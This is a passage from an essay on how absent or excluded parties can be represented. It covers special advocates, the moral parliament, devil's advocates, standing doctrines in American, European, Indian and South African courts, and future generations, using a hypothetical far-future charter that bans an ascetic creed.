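In 2015 the amicus Amy Jeffress argued that the FBI should not be free to search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes, and the judge rejected her argument. Three years later another judge agreed with several of the amici's criticisms of the FBI's search procedures and refused to approve them as they stood. The government could appeal that ruling, whereas the amici had no right to appeal in 2015, although the court can refer a legal question to a higher court.

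Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how it handled secret evidence in deportation cases. A special advocate is a security-cleared barrister whom a government law officer appoints to represent a person's interests in the closed part of a hearing. Under the 1997 Act, the advocate is not responsible to that person. Parliament has since allowed closed hearings in ordinary civil claims too.

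A special advocate can talk freely with the person whose interests she represents, and with his own lawyers, until she sees the secret evidence. After that she needs the tribunal's permission to communicate with him about the case, and the government can object. He can still write to her, but she cannot tell him what to write about. The secret evidence might be that he met a bomb-maker in Leeds on a particular Tuesday. He may have been in hospital that day, but she cannot ask him, and he does not know that the date matters. She can test whether the evidence is consistent, but she will often have no other version of events to offer.

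In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a person under tight government restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. This helped, but Ian Macdonald, an experienced special advocate, had already resigned in 2004 because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to detention without trial.

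Losing contact with the people concerned hampers an advocate for a person much more than an advocate for a view. Jeffress could argue about the FBI's powers without asking anyone about their whereabouts. If the delegates' case against the ascetics rests on secret reports that believers have kidnapped people, somebody must be able to ask believers about the reports, because only they can explain them. If the case rests on the claim that pain has no value, an amicus who knows the creed's books can answer it without any contact.

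### The moral parliament

A court's amicus usually defends a position that somebody has held recently, but a view can have an advocate even if nobody has ever held it. In 2009 Nick Bostrom described a method he had developed with the philosopher Toby Ord for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The members bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. According to Arbital, one attraction of the model is that members can use most of their limited influence on the few decisions that matter most under their theory.

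Suppose the charter's delegates, taken together, give a 60% chance to the view that all pain is bad, 38% to the view that adults should live as they choose, and 2% to the ascetic creed. If a parliament of 100 members were divided in the same proportions, the 60 anti-pain members would win every simple majority vote and have no reason to bargain.

Bostrom deals with this by having the members believe, wrongly, that they are voting in a lottery, in which an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. The two ascetic members then have something to trade, because their votes would raise the anti-pain side's chances from 60% to 62% on every question the ascetics do not care about. In return they might ask for a small territory with a minimum age for painful rites. To get a majority for it, they would need 11 votes besides their own two and the liberty side's 38. The parliament secretly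 adopts whichever option gets the most votes, which avoids the risks of an actual lottery.

Seats in the parliament depend on how plausible the delegates find a view, not directly on how many people believe it. A philosopher's new theory can have members, while a creed with a billion followers has none if the delegates are certain that it is false. The parliament therefore protects a view from being outvoted by people who think it might be right, but it does nothing for views that everyone present dismisses, which are the ones most likely to be excluded.

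Cederborg's objection from the debate over CEV applies to the imagined lottery. If a dictator is picked at random when bargaining fails, participants who want a hell for everyone else can extort concessions from the rest over the whole future, even if they are only 1% of the total. Arbital calls such participants "spoilants", but only if they want to make things worse for others and aren't bluffing.

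The danger depends on how the harm from a spoilant's victory compares with the benefit from anyone else's. Suppose a fraction *s* of the participants are spoilants, a spoilant's victory would be worth −*h* to each ordinary participant, and any other victory would lead to a good future worth 1. The lottery is then worth (1 − *s*) − *sh* to an ordinary participant, which is negative when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *h*). In Cederborg's example *h* is 100, so 1% is enough. If *h* is only 10, spoilants must make up about 9% of the participants.

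Dividing resources instead of chances would not remove the problem by itself. A spoilant with 1% of the galaxies could still do 100 times as much harm with each galaxy as others could do good with one. The participants would also need a rule that nobody may use their share to hurt people without their consent.

A consent rule matters to the ascetics because their opponents could easily mistake them for spoilants. A delegate who scores every hour of severe pain at −100 would conclude that an ascetic galaxy is a catastrophe and that the creed is extorting everyone else. But the ascetics want a kind of life for themselves, while a spoilant wants other people's lives to go badly by those people's own standards. The rule separates the two, although the delegates would still have to decide what counts as consent, especially for anyone who grows up in the creed.

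### Does it matter whether the advocate believes it?

Whoever imagines a moral parliament has to write the speeches for every side. John Stuart Mill thought this was a poor way to understand an opponent. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that we have to hear the other side's arguments "from persons who actually believe them", who defend them in earnest and do their utmost for them, and not only from our own teachers, who present them along with refutations. Otherwise we never meet the arguments in their most persuasive form or feel the full difficulty that our own view has to overcome.

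Mill preferred to hear a position from someone who believed it, but he accepted a skilful impersonator when there was none. He noted that the Catholic Church listened to a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, we must imagine them and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up".

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with people playing devil's advocate. The rest of the group either did not know the role-player's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was saying, or knew that she agreed with it. The sincere dissenter stimulated other people's thinking more than the role-player did in any of these conditions. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth and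 her colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to produce more arguments for the opinion they already held.

The role weakened even an advocate whom the group knew to be sincere. Perhaps people who know that someone has the job of disagreeing treat her objections as a formality and feel that they have done their duty by listening. The United States Law Week's *A Supreme Court First* (2017) mentions that Chief Justice Roberts customarily thanks appointed amici for having "ably discharged" their responsibility, a phrase that suits someone who has completed an assignment.

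Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) used a different method and reached a result compatible with Nemeth's. They studied how groups choose information before making a decision. People tend to choose information that favours what they already prefer, and real disagreement within a group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Courts should not give up on appointed advocates because of these results. Laboratory discussions are short, while an appointed amicus may spend months on a brief, and judges are used to lawyers who argue for things they do not believe. The experiments also measured how people thought and searched for information, not whether a court reaches the right answer. And a sincere dissenter can be a bad lawyer. If the exile gave a passionate speech about her faith and missed the flaw in the delegates' evidence, the ascetics might have been better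 off with a sceptic who found it.

Mill also worried that someone who does not hold a view may fail to find its best arguments, and Nemeth's experiment does not show whether he was right. The risk is probably small when the question is how to read a sentencing statute, because any good lawyer knows what counts as a reason. It is much greater for the ascetic creed, whose followers think that freely chosen pain is good in itself. An outsider may defend the creed by arguing that hardship builds character or does little harm, and its followers would find both arguments irrelevant.

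The delegates can reach at least one believer, so they have no reason to begin with Mill's second choice. They could let the exile speak by video and give her a lawyer who takes instructions from her. They could also appoint an amicus to examine the case for the ban, and ask the exile to read the brief before anyone files it. If a doctrine survives only in the founder's writings, an amicus may be the only advocate available. In that case, the delegates should remember how easily people dismiss someone whose job is to disagree.

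## Who has standing to challenge an exclusion

If the delegates adopt the charter with the ban, no judge will have a case in which to appoint a guardian ad litem or an amicus until someone challenges the ban. The court will ask whether the challenger has standing before it considers her arguments about the creed.

Excluded people may be unable to challenge their exclusion because standing can depend on the status they were denied. The charter lets recognised value systems complain about their treatment, but the ascetics' complaint is that it does not recognise theirs. An AI adherent would have to count as a person before a court would hear its argument that it should. Courts can avoid this circularity by assuming the claimant has the disputed status until they decide whether it does, as many do when a dissolved association contests its dissolution. But this only helps claimants who can come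 to court. Others need a representative, and the rules about who may represent them can also be circular.

Thirteen foster children in North Carolina are suing state officials and seven counties over the foster care system, on behalf of about 11,000 children. Because they are minors, they sue through eight adults, called next friends. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed the case because none of the adults had shown a "significant relationship" with the child they represented. The National Association of Counsel for Children (2026) and three other groups, in a brief supporting the children, call the result a "constitutional catch-22", since children can challenge the system only through adults they are close to, but the system keeps moving them away from such adults. According to the complaint, a quarter of the North Carolina foster children who are hardest to place have moved at least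 fifty times.

### Next friends in American courts

To have standing in a United States federal court, a claimant has to show that she has suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that the court could remedy it. A next friend does not need an injury of her own because she relies on the injury of the person she speaks for, whom lawyers call the real party in interest.

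The U.S. Supreme Court explained who may do this in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Gene Simmons had killed sixteen people, fourteen of them members of his family. Two juries sentenced him to death, and each time he told the court that he wanted no appeal. Jonas Whitmore, another prisoner on Arkansas's death row, tried to appeal for him. The Court held that a next friend must meet at least two conditions:

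- She must explain why the real party cannot appear, "such as inaccessibility, mental incompetence, or other disability".
- She must be "truly dedicated to the best interests" of the real party.

A next friend must prove that the person they represent cannot appear on their own behalf, and that they are truly dedicated to that person's best interests. In Whitmore v. Arkansas (1990), Jonas Whitmore, a death row prisoner, tried to appeal on behalf of another, Ronald Simmons. Whitmore failed the first requirement because Simmons could have appealed and had decided not to. Simmons understood the possible grounds of appeal, and he told a psychiatrist that it would be a terrible miscarriage of justice for someone to kill people and not be executed.

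The second condition uses the best-interests standard, so a judge who shared the delegates' view of pain could doubt that anyone trying to lift the ban met it.

The Court also mentioned a suggestion that a next friend "must have some significant relationship" with the real party. It did not need to decide whether this was a requirement, and lower courts have disagreed about it since.

The Fourth Circuit's *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2002) takes the strict view. American forces had captured Yaser Hamdi in Afghanistan and were holding him without access to a lawyer in a naval prison in Virginia. Frank Dunham, a federal public defender, asked a court to examine the detention. So did Christian Peregrim, a private citizen from New Jersey who was worried about the rule of law. Neither had met Hamdi. The judges accepted that Dunham was sincere, but thought there was no principled way to distinguish him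 from someone who wanted attention. Dunham admitted that Hamdi might call him a "Christian infidel" and refuse his help.

Hamdi's father was in contact with Dunham and later filed his own petition, which reached the Supreme Court. In 2004 the justices held that Hamdi was entitled to contest his detention. The strict rule did not keep his case out of court, because a relative could bring it. The Fourth Circuit had noted that Hamdi had significant relationships, and that without them "this might be a different case".

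The Ninth Circuit's *Coalition of Clergy, Lawyers, and Professors v. Bush* (2002) leaves a little more room to represent such people. The coalition had petitioned on behalf of all the prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The government conceded that, in practice, the prisoners did not have free access to a court, but they had received visits from the Red Cross and diplomats, and some of their families had filed petitions. The judges required a significant relationship with the prisoners and rejected the coalition because it had none. They added that significance is relative, so if a prisoner has no relative, friend or diplomat willing to act, someone with "some" relationship that conveys a degree of authority or consent might be enough.

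In *Doe v. Hochul* (2025), the Second Circuit dropped the requirement that a next friend have a significant relationship with the person represented, but imposed a different one. A social worker using the name Mary Doe wanted to sue on behalf of every viable fetus in New York over a 2019 state law that removed abortion from the criminal code and abolished the crime of fetal homicide. The trial judge refused to appoint her as next friend because she had no significant relationship with any of the fetuses. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, because the federal rule on next friends does not mention relationships and the court had earlier let a committee of teachers sue for their school's pupils. A relationship is evidence of dedication, and judges should be sceptical of a next friend who has little or none, but they may not treat its absence as decisive.

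Doe still lost because she had not described a single fetus that faced an injury from the law, though the judges accepted that some almost certainly did. A next friend, like an association suing for its members, must describe at least one real party who would have standing. She need not name the party, but the court must know enough to see that somebody faces a particular, imminent injury.

A later version of the complaint described a fetus under the pseudonym Baby Nicholas, with his mother and grandmother as proposed next friends. The judges accepted the description and held that his birth had not ended the claim, because pregnancy is too short for a court to finish a case. But the danger the complaint described came from his mother's violent former partner, and nothing suggested that the new law would make the man attack her. The claim therefore failed on causation, and the court did not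 decide whether a fetus can have a next friend.

In the ascetics' case, this decision would let the campaigner sue for a believer she has never met, provided that she shows her dedication and describes his circumstances and the threat of arrest. It would not let her sue for descendants on the ground that some will almost certainly exist.

### The foster children's appeal

The North Carolina case is now before the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether foster children are the "different case" it mentioned in 2002. In *NC foster care system 'in crisis,' according to appellate filing*, Kokai (2026) reports the children's lawyers' argument that for more than three centuries courts have let "any person" sue on a child's behalf, particularly when the child's guardian is the alleged wrongdoer. The children are suing the counties that have legal custody of them.

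In the *Response Brief of Appellees*, Little, Wellman and colleagues (2026) argue for the state and counties that the children are not isolated. Three of them are siblings whose grandparents want to adopt them and whose aunt and uncle looked after them for months, but their next friend is a foster parent who had apparently never met them. The defendants accuse A Better Childhood, the New York advocacy group leading the lawsuit, of passing over relatives in favor of its own recruits. The defendants also point out that the children could have sued again with different next friends.

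This argument is good for the siblings, although relatives who hope to adopt may hesitate to sue the agencies that have custody. The argument is much weaker for a child who has nobody. The trial judge also rejected Steven Bolch, who had fostered one of the children for 18 months, because the complaint did not explain whether they were still close. If a former foster parent does not qualify, a child who has moved every few weeks is unlikely to know anyone who does.

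A second judge, Matthew Orso, refused in April 2026 to reconsider the dismissal. According to Kokai's article in the Carolina Journal, he reasoned that without proper next friends for the children he had no jurisdiction over anything in the case, "including appointing a guardian ad litem". Both sides had filed briefs by September 2026, and the Fourth Circuit had apparently not ruled by early December.

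The charter's delegates could avoid this problem by letting a court appoint a guardian before it decides who has standing. The guardian could then look for a suitable next friend, or explain why there is none.

### Suing over someone else's rights

Sometimes a person can sue in her own name, rather than as a next friend, and argue that a law violates somebody else's rights. Lawyers call this third-party standing. She must have an injury of her own. Bradley and Young (2021), in *Unpacking Third-Party Standing*, explain that the Supreme Court normally also requires her to have a close relationship with the holder of the right, and something must hinder the holder from suing.

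Bradley and Young find that the Court often ignores its own test, and they think the results make more sense if the people who invoke it are divided into groups. Some must obey the law they are challenging. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), for example, the Court let Louisiana doctors rely on their patients' right to abortion to challenge a law that required the doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Others, such as the criminal defence lawyers in *Kowalski v. Tesmer* (2004), suffer a side effect of a law that regulates somebody else. The Court turned those lawyers away when they challenged a state's refusal to appoint counsel for poor defendants. Bradley and Young put next friends and class actions, in which a few people sue for many, in a separate group of representatives.

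Letting one person rely on another's rights in court can help people who have been shut out. Some American homeowners used to sign covenants promising not to sell to Black buyers. In *Barrows v. Jackson* (1953), the Supreme Court let a homeowner who was sued for damages after breaking such a covenant defend herself by relying on the buyers' rights.

The owner of a retreat house could use the same argument if the charter punished her for hosting ascetic rites. She would have an injury of her own and some relationship with her guests, whose fear of arrest would explain why they were not in court. But her interests are not identical to theirs. She might drop the case if the delegates offered to compensate her for lost bookings.

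Suits by third parties work better against a prohibition than against the loss of a share of resources or a say in decisions. If the delegates forbid the creed's practice, they also regulate landlords, teachers and suppliers, who can sue. Declining to give the creed a galaxy imposes no duty on anyone, so a company that had hoped to transport the settlers would be in much the same position as the defence lawyers.

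### Representatives and associations in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Applicants must claim to be victims of a violation. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, explains that this includes some people the violation has not directly affected. A close relative of a dead victim may be an indirect victim, and a person who falls within the scope of a law may be a potential victim before anyone has enforced it against her. An ascetic living in a member state that banned her creed could therefore complain before the state enforced the ban against her.

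Valentin Câmpeanu, a Roma man with HIV and a severe mental disability, died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital in 2004, aged 18. His mother had abandoned him at birth, and he had no relatives to complain for him. Monitors from the Centre for Legal Resources, a human rights organisation, had seen him that day in an unheated room, without proper clothing. He had never authorised the Centre to act for him, and Romania had failed to appoint a guardian who could have done so.

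In *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), the court let the Centre represent Câmpeanu, stressing that the circumstances were exceptional. The allegations were serious, nobody else could bring them, and Romanian authorities had dealt with the Centre in earlier proceedings without disputing its right to act. If the court had refused, Romania could have escaped responsibility because it had left Câmpeanu without a guardian. This directly answers the circular problem the foster children faced, since a state may not defeat a claim by relying on an absence it caused.

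The court put limits on this approach a year later in *Lambert and Others v. France* (2015). Vincent Lambert had been in a vegetative state since a road accident in 2008. His doctors planned to stop artificial feeding, and his wife agreed, but his parents and two of his siblings objected and wanted to complain to Strasbourg in his name. The court asked whether he risked losing effective protection of his rights if they could not speak for him, and whether their interests conflicted with his.

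For two reasons, the court did not let Lambert's relatives speak in his name. They could raise the right to life on their own behalf, so the refusal would not keep the issue out of court. There was also evidence that Lambert had said he would not want to live in such a condition, so the judges could not assume that his parents wanted what he wanted. The court heard the relatives' own complaint and found no violation.

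The European Court of Human Rights applies different rules to associations that sue over climate change. In 2016 more than a thousand Swiss women of retirement age formed KlimaSeniorinnen, which argued that older women were especially likely to die in heatwaves. Swiss courts refused to consider its case against the government's climate policy, so the association and four of its members took the case to the European Court.

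As Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, describes, the judges worried that climate change affects everyone to some extent. If all those people could sue, the court would be open to an *actio popularis*, a case that any member of the public may bring about a general wrong. They therefore required an individual to show that her exposure to the effects of climate change was especially intense and that there was a pressing need to protect her personally. None of the four women met this test, although they had medical evidence. An association, by contrast, can sue if it meets three criteria:

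1. It is lawfully established.
2. It has the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members, or of other affected people in the country, against climate change.
3. It is genuinely qualified to represent those people.

The Swiss association KlimaSeniorinnen met the European Court of Human Rights' conditions for suing on its members' behalf, and it won in April 2024. Its members did not need to qualify as victims. In the United States, by contrast, an association must describe at least one member who could have sued alone, a rule the Second Circuit applied to Mary Doe.

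Judge Eicke, in a separate opinion, thought the new rule risked letting in the *actio popularis* that the convention excludes. Wewerinke-Singh expects the judgment to press national courts to relax their own standing rules, because the Strasbourg court also held that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to justice. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), however, the court declined to extend the rule to environmental groups complaining about toxic waste, explaining that climate change is a common concern of humankind and requires sharing burdens between generations. Critics reply that pollution can also cross borders and outlast a generation.

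A dispute about the far future has both features the court mentioned, so the ascetics could argue for borrowing the rule, but they would have trouble meeting the criteria. A country that bans their creed will probably not register an association for it, so exiles would have to found one abroad. The court would then want evidence that the association represented believers in hiding, and the most convincing evidence, a list of members, would also be the most dangerous to them.

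### Suits that anyone may bring

Some countries do not require the person suing to have any connection with the victims. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), Justice Bhagwati held that any member of the public acting in good faith could go to court for people who could not do so because of poverty, helplessness, disability or social disadvantage. He would accept a letter instead of a formal petition. He would not hear people acting for private profit or political motives, so judges have to determine why someone is suing, which is difficult.

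Section 38 of South Africa's constitution lists who may complain that someone has infringed or threatened a right in its Bill of Rights. The list includes a person acting for someone who cannot act in their own name, a person acting in the interest of a group, an association acting for its members, and anyone acting in the public interest.

In *Lawyers for Human Rights v. Minister of Home Affairs* (2004), an organisation relied on public-interest standing to challenge the detention of foreigners at ports of entry, many of whom could hardly have sued for themselves. South Africa's Constitutional Court set out factors for deciding whether someone is genuinely acting in the public interest. Judges should consider whether there is another reasonable and effective way to bring the challenge, and whether the remedy would apply generally and to the future. They should also consider whom it would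 affect, how vulnerable those people are, and what opportunity they have had to present evidence and argument.

Any of the charter's opponents could meet most of these conditions, since the ban is general and indefinite. The court would still want to know why the ascetics were absent, and it could ask the campaigner to obtain anonymous statements from believers. That seems a better use of a judge's time than measuring how close the campaigner is to them.

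### The case for strict standing

Judges who want strict rules start from a competent person's right to keep silent. They argue that someone who speaks for him uninvited may have conflicting interests, or may care more about a cause than about him. If courts let such people in, they say, political activists will bring so many cases that genuine victims have to wait. They conclude that only the injured person or someone close to him should be able to sue.

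Simmons's silence is the best example of one that others should respect. He knew what an appeal was, lawyers had gone through the possible grounds with him, and a judge had questioned him. None of this is true of the ascetics. A person's silence shows what she has decided only if she knew about the question and could have answered it safely.

Some believers may not want to be rescued. People who value hardship may see the ban as another trial to endure and think it shameful to ask a court for comfort. But if a court lifted the ban, they could still refuse the territory, whereas Whitmore would have forced Simmons through an appeal he had rejected. Courts can reasonably demand less authority from a next friend who wants to give absent people another option than from one who wants to overturn their decision. Courts should be more careful if the lawsuit could expose believers to the police.

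In his dissent in *Whitmore*, Justice Marshall argued that an individual cannot waive certain protections. If the Constitution forbids an execution that no appeal court has reviewed, he thought, the prisoner's consent cannot make it lawful. Similarly, the ban on the ascetics affects children who are not yet believers, and a community of adults that accepted it could not do so on the children's behalf.

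The worry about conflicts of interest is justified, but a close relationship does not remove it. Lambert's parents were close relatives, yet the Strasbourg court doubted that they wanted what he had wanted. The legal custodians of the North Carolina children are the defendants. A mother who has left her ascetic daughter's creed and now supports the ban would pass the relationship test, even though she might sue intending to lose or settle on terms her daughter would hate, while the campaigner would fail it. A judge worried about conflicts should ask about them directly, as the court did in *Lambert*.

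People who use the absent as a pretext are harder to deal with. Chief Justice Rehnquist, quoted by the Ninth Circuit, feared that a next friend might make the real party "a pawn to be manipulated on a chessboard larger than his own case". Little, Wellman and colleagues accuse A Better Childhood of something like this. Under open standing, opponents of the creed could also sue in the name of ascetic children and ask a court to make the ban harsher. Texas created similarly open standing in 2021, when it let private citizens sue people who help a woman get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, even if those citizens have nothing to do with her. Bradley and Young observe that commentators who usually favour broad standing strongly criticised the Texas law.

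Courts usually have evidence for telling a sincere stranger from an attention-seeker, and they make similar judgements when they choose guardians, although the Fourth Circuit thought they had no principled way to do it. They can ask what the candidate did before the case became famous, who pays her, and what she will do if the absent people disagree with her. The First Circuit let a doctor sue for Rhode Island foster children he had never met, because nothing suggested that he had a motive other than concern for their wellbeing. Courts can also prefer whichever willing candidate is closest to the absent person. Under that rule, Hamdi's father would have come before the public defender, and Câmpeanu would still have had a representative.

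The judges in *Hamdi* also worried that strangers would use the courts to pursue aims "better suited to political than judicial resolution". Leaving such aims to politics is usually sensible, because people who lose in court can try to persuade voters. But the ascetics have no vote on the charter, most of them cannot campaign without risking arrest, and they would have to appeal to the body that excluded them.

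The Seventh Circuit once predicted that "cause" suits would flood the federal courts if anyone could sue for anyone. India's experience partly supports this. In 2010 its Supreme Court told lower courts to check petitioners' credentials and impose heavy costs on frivolous public-interest suits. But a representative case can also save work. One association represented more than a thousand Swiss women, and one lawsuit could settle the claims of 11,000 foster children.

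Sefkow-Werner suspects that the Strasbourg court made its standing test for individuals so strict partly to limit a growing number of cases, and wonders whether anyone will ever pass it. A body that divides the far future once will not face thousands of similar challenges. If it did, it could dismiss weak claims early rather than limit who can bring them, because a claimant's closeness to the victim is a poor guide to the claim's merit.

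So the charter's court has good reasons to require a next friend to explain why the ascetics are absent, to be dedicated to what they want, and to have no serious conflicts of interest. It should also ask whether someone closer to them is able and willing to act. It has much less reason to reject a next friend merely because she is a stranger.

Requiring her to describe an actual victim is more defensible. The requirement stops people from suing over imaginary harms, and it is easy to meet in a suit on behalf of a believer in hiding. But it would rule out any challenge on behalf of the descendants, however certain it became that the ban would affect them, so a court that adopted it would need a separate rule for suits for future generations.

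### The tests applied to the ascetics

The table shows who could bring a challenge for each group of absent holders if the charter created a court that could strike down the ban and the court used one of these tests.

| Test | Living adherents in hiding | Unborn descendants | AI adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next friend with a significant relationship (*Hamdi*) | A relative or fellow believer could sue, but the campaigner probably could not | Nobody, since no one can have a relationship with them yet | Perhaps someone who has worked closely with the system, if the court accepts that it can have rights |
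| Next friend who describes a victim (*Doe v. Hochul*) | The campaigner could sue, using a pseudonym for the believer | Nobody, since there is no one to describe | Describing a system is easy, but the court must accept that it can suffer an injury |
| Third-party standing | The owner of a retreat house that the ban regulates | Probably nobody, though parents could sue over their own right to teach the creed | The system's operator, again only if the system can have rights |
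| Exceptional representation (*Câmpeanu* and *Lambert*) | Possible if believers cannot safely authorise anyone and the representative has no conflict of interest | Unlikely, since the test was made for a person who had lived | Unlikely while no law recognises them as persons |
| Association (*KlimaSeniorinnen*) | An exiles' association, if it can register somewhere and show that it represents believers | Only indirectly, through a case for living believers | Only indirectly, as with descendants |
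| Public interest (South Africa) | Anyone acting genuinely in the public interest | Probably the same, because the remedy would apply to the future | Possibly the same, because a challenge to the whole ban need not settle whether they are persons |

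## People who do not exist yet

The ascetics' descendants fare worst under the rules of standing, because most courts want someone to describe a particular victim, and nobody can describe a person who has not been conceived. Some philosophers agree with the courts and give three reasons to doubt that anyone can speak for unborn people: the unborn may have no rights, our choices affect which of them will ever exist, and we do not know what they will value. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) defends public offices for future generations against the same three arguments, which therefore apply to political representation as well as court cases.

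### Whether unborn people have rights

If a right must belong to somebody who exists, an ascetic who has not been born has no rights for a representative to assert. González-Ricoy and Rey report two replies. One is that future people will have rights once they exist, and we must already take those future rights into account. The other is that we can have duties that do not correspond to anybody's rights.

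The idea of future rights provides a strong argument against a ban. Suppose the charter makes practising the creed a crime, and the police arrest a woman for it in 2300. By then she exists and has the same rights as anyone else alive. The delegates cannot excuse themselves by saying that she had not been born when they voted, just as someone who hides a time bomb under a school cannot use that excuse for victims born after he set the timer.

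The idea is less effective against the delegates' refusal to give the creed a territory. The woman would have to show that people are born entitled to some share of the universe, which is much more controversial than a right not to be imprisoned for their beliefs.

The descendants also have a stronger claim to a say in the charter than future people have to a say in climate policy. Many democratic theorists think people should have a say in any decision that affects their interests. Others think only people legally bound by a decision are entitled to one. On this stricter view, as González-Ricoy and Rey explain, future people probably have no right to a say in today's climate policy, because it affects them without binding them. A permanent charter enforced by AI systems would bind everyone born under it, so the descendants would have a claim on either view.

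### Why different choices produce different people

Another obstacle is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large change in policy affects where people live and work, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would be a different child. After enough generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the change. Suppose a country uses up its energy reserves, and people two centuries later have hard lives that are still worth living. They cannot say that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born.

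The same is probably true of the woman arrested in 2300. If the delegates had given the creed a galaxy, her ancestors would have met other people, or the same people at other times. So she cannot say the delegates' vote left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

But she can complain about her arrest, because the police could release her tomorrow without changing who her parents were. Fuel burnt by an earlier generation is gone before she is born, whereas officials apply the ban to her during her lifetime. So the non-identity problem is a reply to a complaint about how the delegates shaped the population, but not to the complaint that they left her with a law nobody can repeal.

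Parfit thought that one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for nobody. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, similarly suggests that we need to represent "the value of human flourishing in the future" and not the claims of individuals. This works for energy policy because almost everyone agrees that poverty is bad. But the delegates think that a future without voluntary pain contains more flourishing, and the ascetics think it contains less. A representative who appealed to flourishing would first have to win the argument about whether voluntary pain adds to it.

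The philosopher Rahul Kumar's solution suits the ascetics better. He argues that we can wrong people as members of a type, without knowing which individuals will belong to it. An employer, for example, owes a safe workplace to whoever takes the job. Likewise, the delegates could owe fair treatment to whoever comes to hold the creed.

### What future people will value

Thompson grants that we know little about what people will want in the distant future, and that they may not care about national parks or need renewable fuels. But he thinks we can safely assume they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. He cites the political theorist Brian Barry, who wrote that our descendants' tastes "are unlikely to include a desire for skin cancer". In *Representing Future Generations*, Lawrence and Reder (2025) raise the possibility that science could serve as a proxy for future people's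 interests.

Neither reply helps the ascetics, because people disagree about whether chosen pain is a harm and no scientist can settle it.

A representative of future believers can still ask what anyone who held the creed would want from the charter. But doctrine can change. Someone appointed in 1880 to speak for the Mormons of 1980 would probably have defended polygamy, which most Mormons had rejected by 1980. Yet nobody knows what they would have believed without government pressure to abandon it.

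### When a ban leaves nobody to object

Unlike a bad climate policy, a ban on a value system may leave no victims who can object to it. If the delegates close the creed's schools, destroy its books and forbid parents to teach it, it may have no believers by 2300. Every child will then grow up with other values and may be content.

This arguably weakens the complaint. Nobody is in prison, and nobody wants anything that the charter forbids. Every school curriculum makes some beliefs rarer, and many possible religions are never founded, without anyone being wronged. If the delegates owed a place to every value system that somebody might have held, they could never finish the charter.

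But if the delegates count only the objections of people who exist later, they will favour the harshest policy. Suppose they expect that denying the creed public money would leave 10,000 believers in 2300, of whom 9,000 would object, while a total ban would leave none. The ban then scores better only because no believers would be left to object. In Câmpeanu's case, the European Court of Human Rights similarly refused to let Romania benefit from having left him without a guardian.

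Each argument is right about a different complaint. Believers who will never be born have no complaint of their own, and a representative should not claim to speak for a trillion of them. But living believers lose the chance to pass on their faith. Some people born under the ban would have found the creed convincing, and they lose the chance to hear of it, though they may never know they lost it. If the delegates are wrong about pain, everyone else also loses the people most likely to notice the error.

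The prospect that nobody will object weakens the case for reserving a territory in the descendants' name, but strengthens the case for hearing the creed's defenders now and preserving its books. If the creed dies out while people are free to read about it and join it, that is some evidence that it had little to offer, but its disappearance is no evidence about its merits if the police stamped it out.

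Living believers' wish to pass on their faith has some legal support. Pedersen and Sulyok (2024), in *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance*, describe *Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, whose low-lying islands are vulnerable to rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had done too little to protect their way of life, so they could not "transmit to their children and future generations their culture and traditions". This violated a treaty article that protects minority cultures and religions.

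The Islanders relied on their own rights, so the committee did not have to decide whether their unborn descendants had any. Ascetic parents could also rely on their own rights, but they would have more trouble, since hardly anyone thought the Islanders' traditions were bad for their children.

### Guardians for posterity

The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli wants courts to appoint someone to represent future people directly. Under the model in *The principle of liberty and legal representation of posterity* (2006), people concerned about the welfare of future generations could ask a national or international court to appoint a guardian for a particular dispute. If the court agreed, the guardian would have standing to bring the case.

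This would avoid the obstacle in *Doe v. Hochul*, where the social worker had to describe an actual fetus that faced an injury. It would also go further than the American statutes on guardians for unborn heirs, which mostly let judges add a guardian to a case that others have started. Because the court chooses the guardian, the applicant does not have to be suitable for the job, so the campaigner could apply and the court could appoint the scholar.

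Two features of the model would limit how useful it is to the ascetics. A court must be able to settle the dispute by applying the law, so the guardian may have nothing to rely on if the charter gives the creed no rights. Ekeli also aims more broadly to protect future people's basic needs, and he defends this aim by appealing to the principle of liberty. A basic-needs standard, like any list of human needs, could lead a guardian to oppose the creed. The liberty argument is more useful to the ascetics, if the court extends it to people who want to use their freedom in unusual ways.

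Ekeli has also proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Each citizen would have an extra vote to elect them, and groups devoted to future people's interests could nominate candidates. The political theorist Andrew Dobson would instead give the extra vote only to members of environmental groups. Thompson objects that Dobson's plan gives some citizens more votes than others, and that Ekeli's requires the government to decide which groups are really devoted to future people's interests. An ascetic party would probably fail that test, since the government would think its creed harmful to the young.

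### Trustees of the power to decide

Thompson thinks the present generation should stop guessing what future people want and act as trustees of the democratic process, so that future citizens can decide for themselves. He calls this democratic trusteeship.

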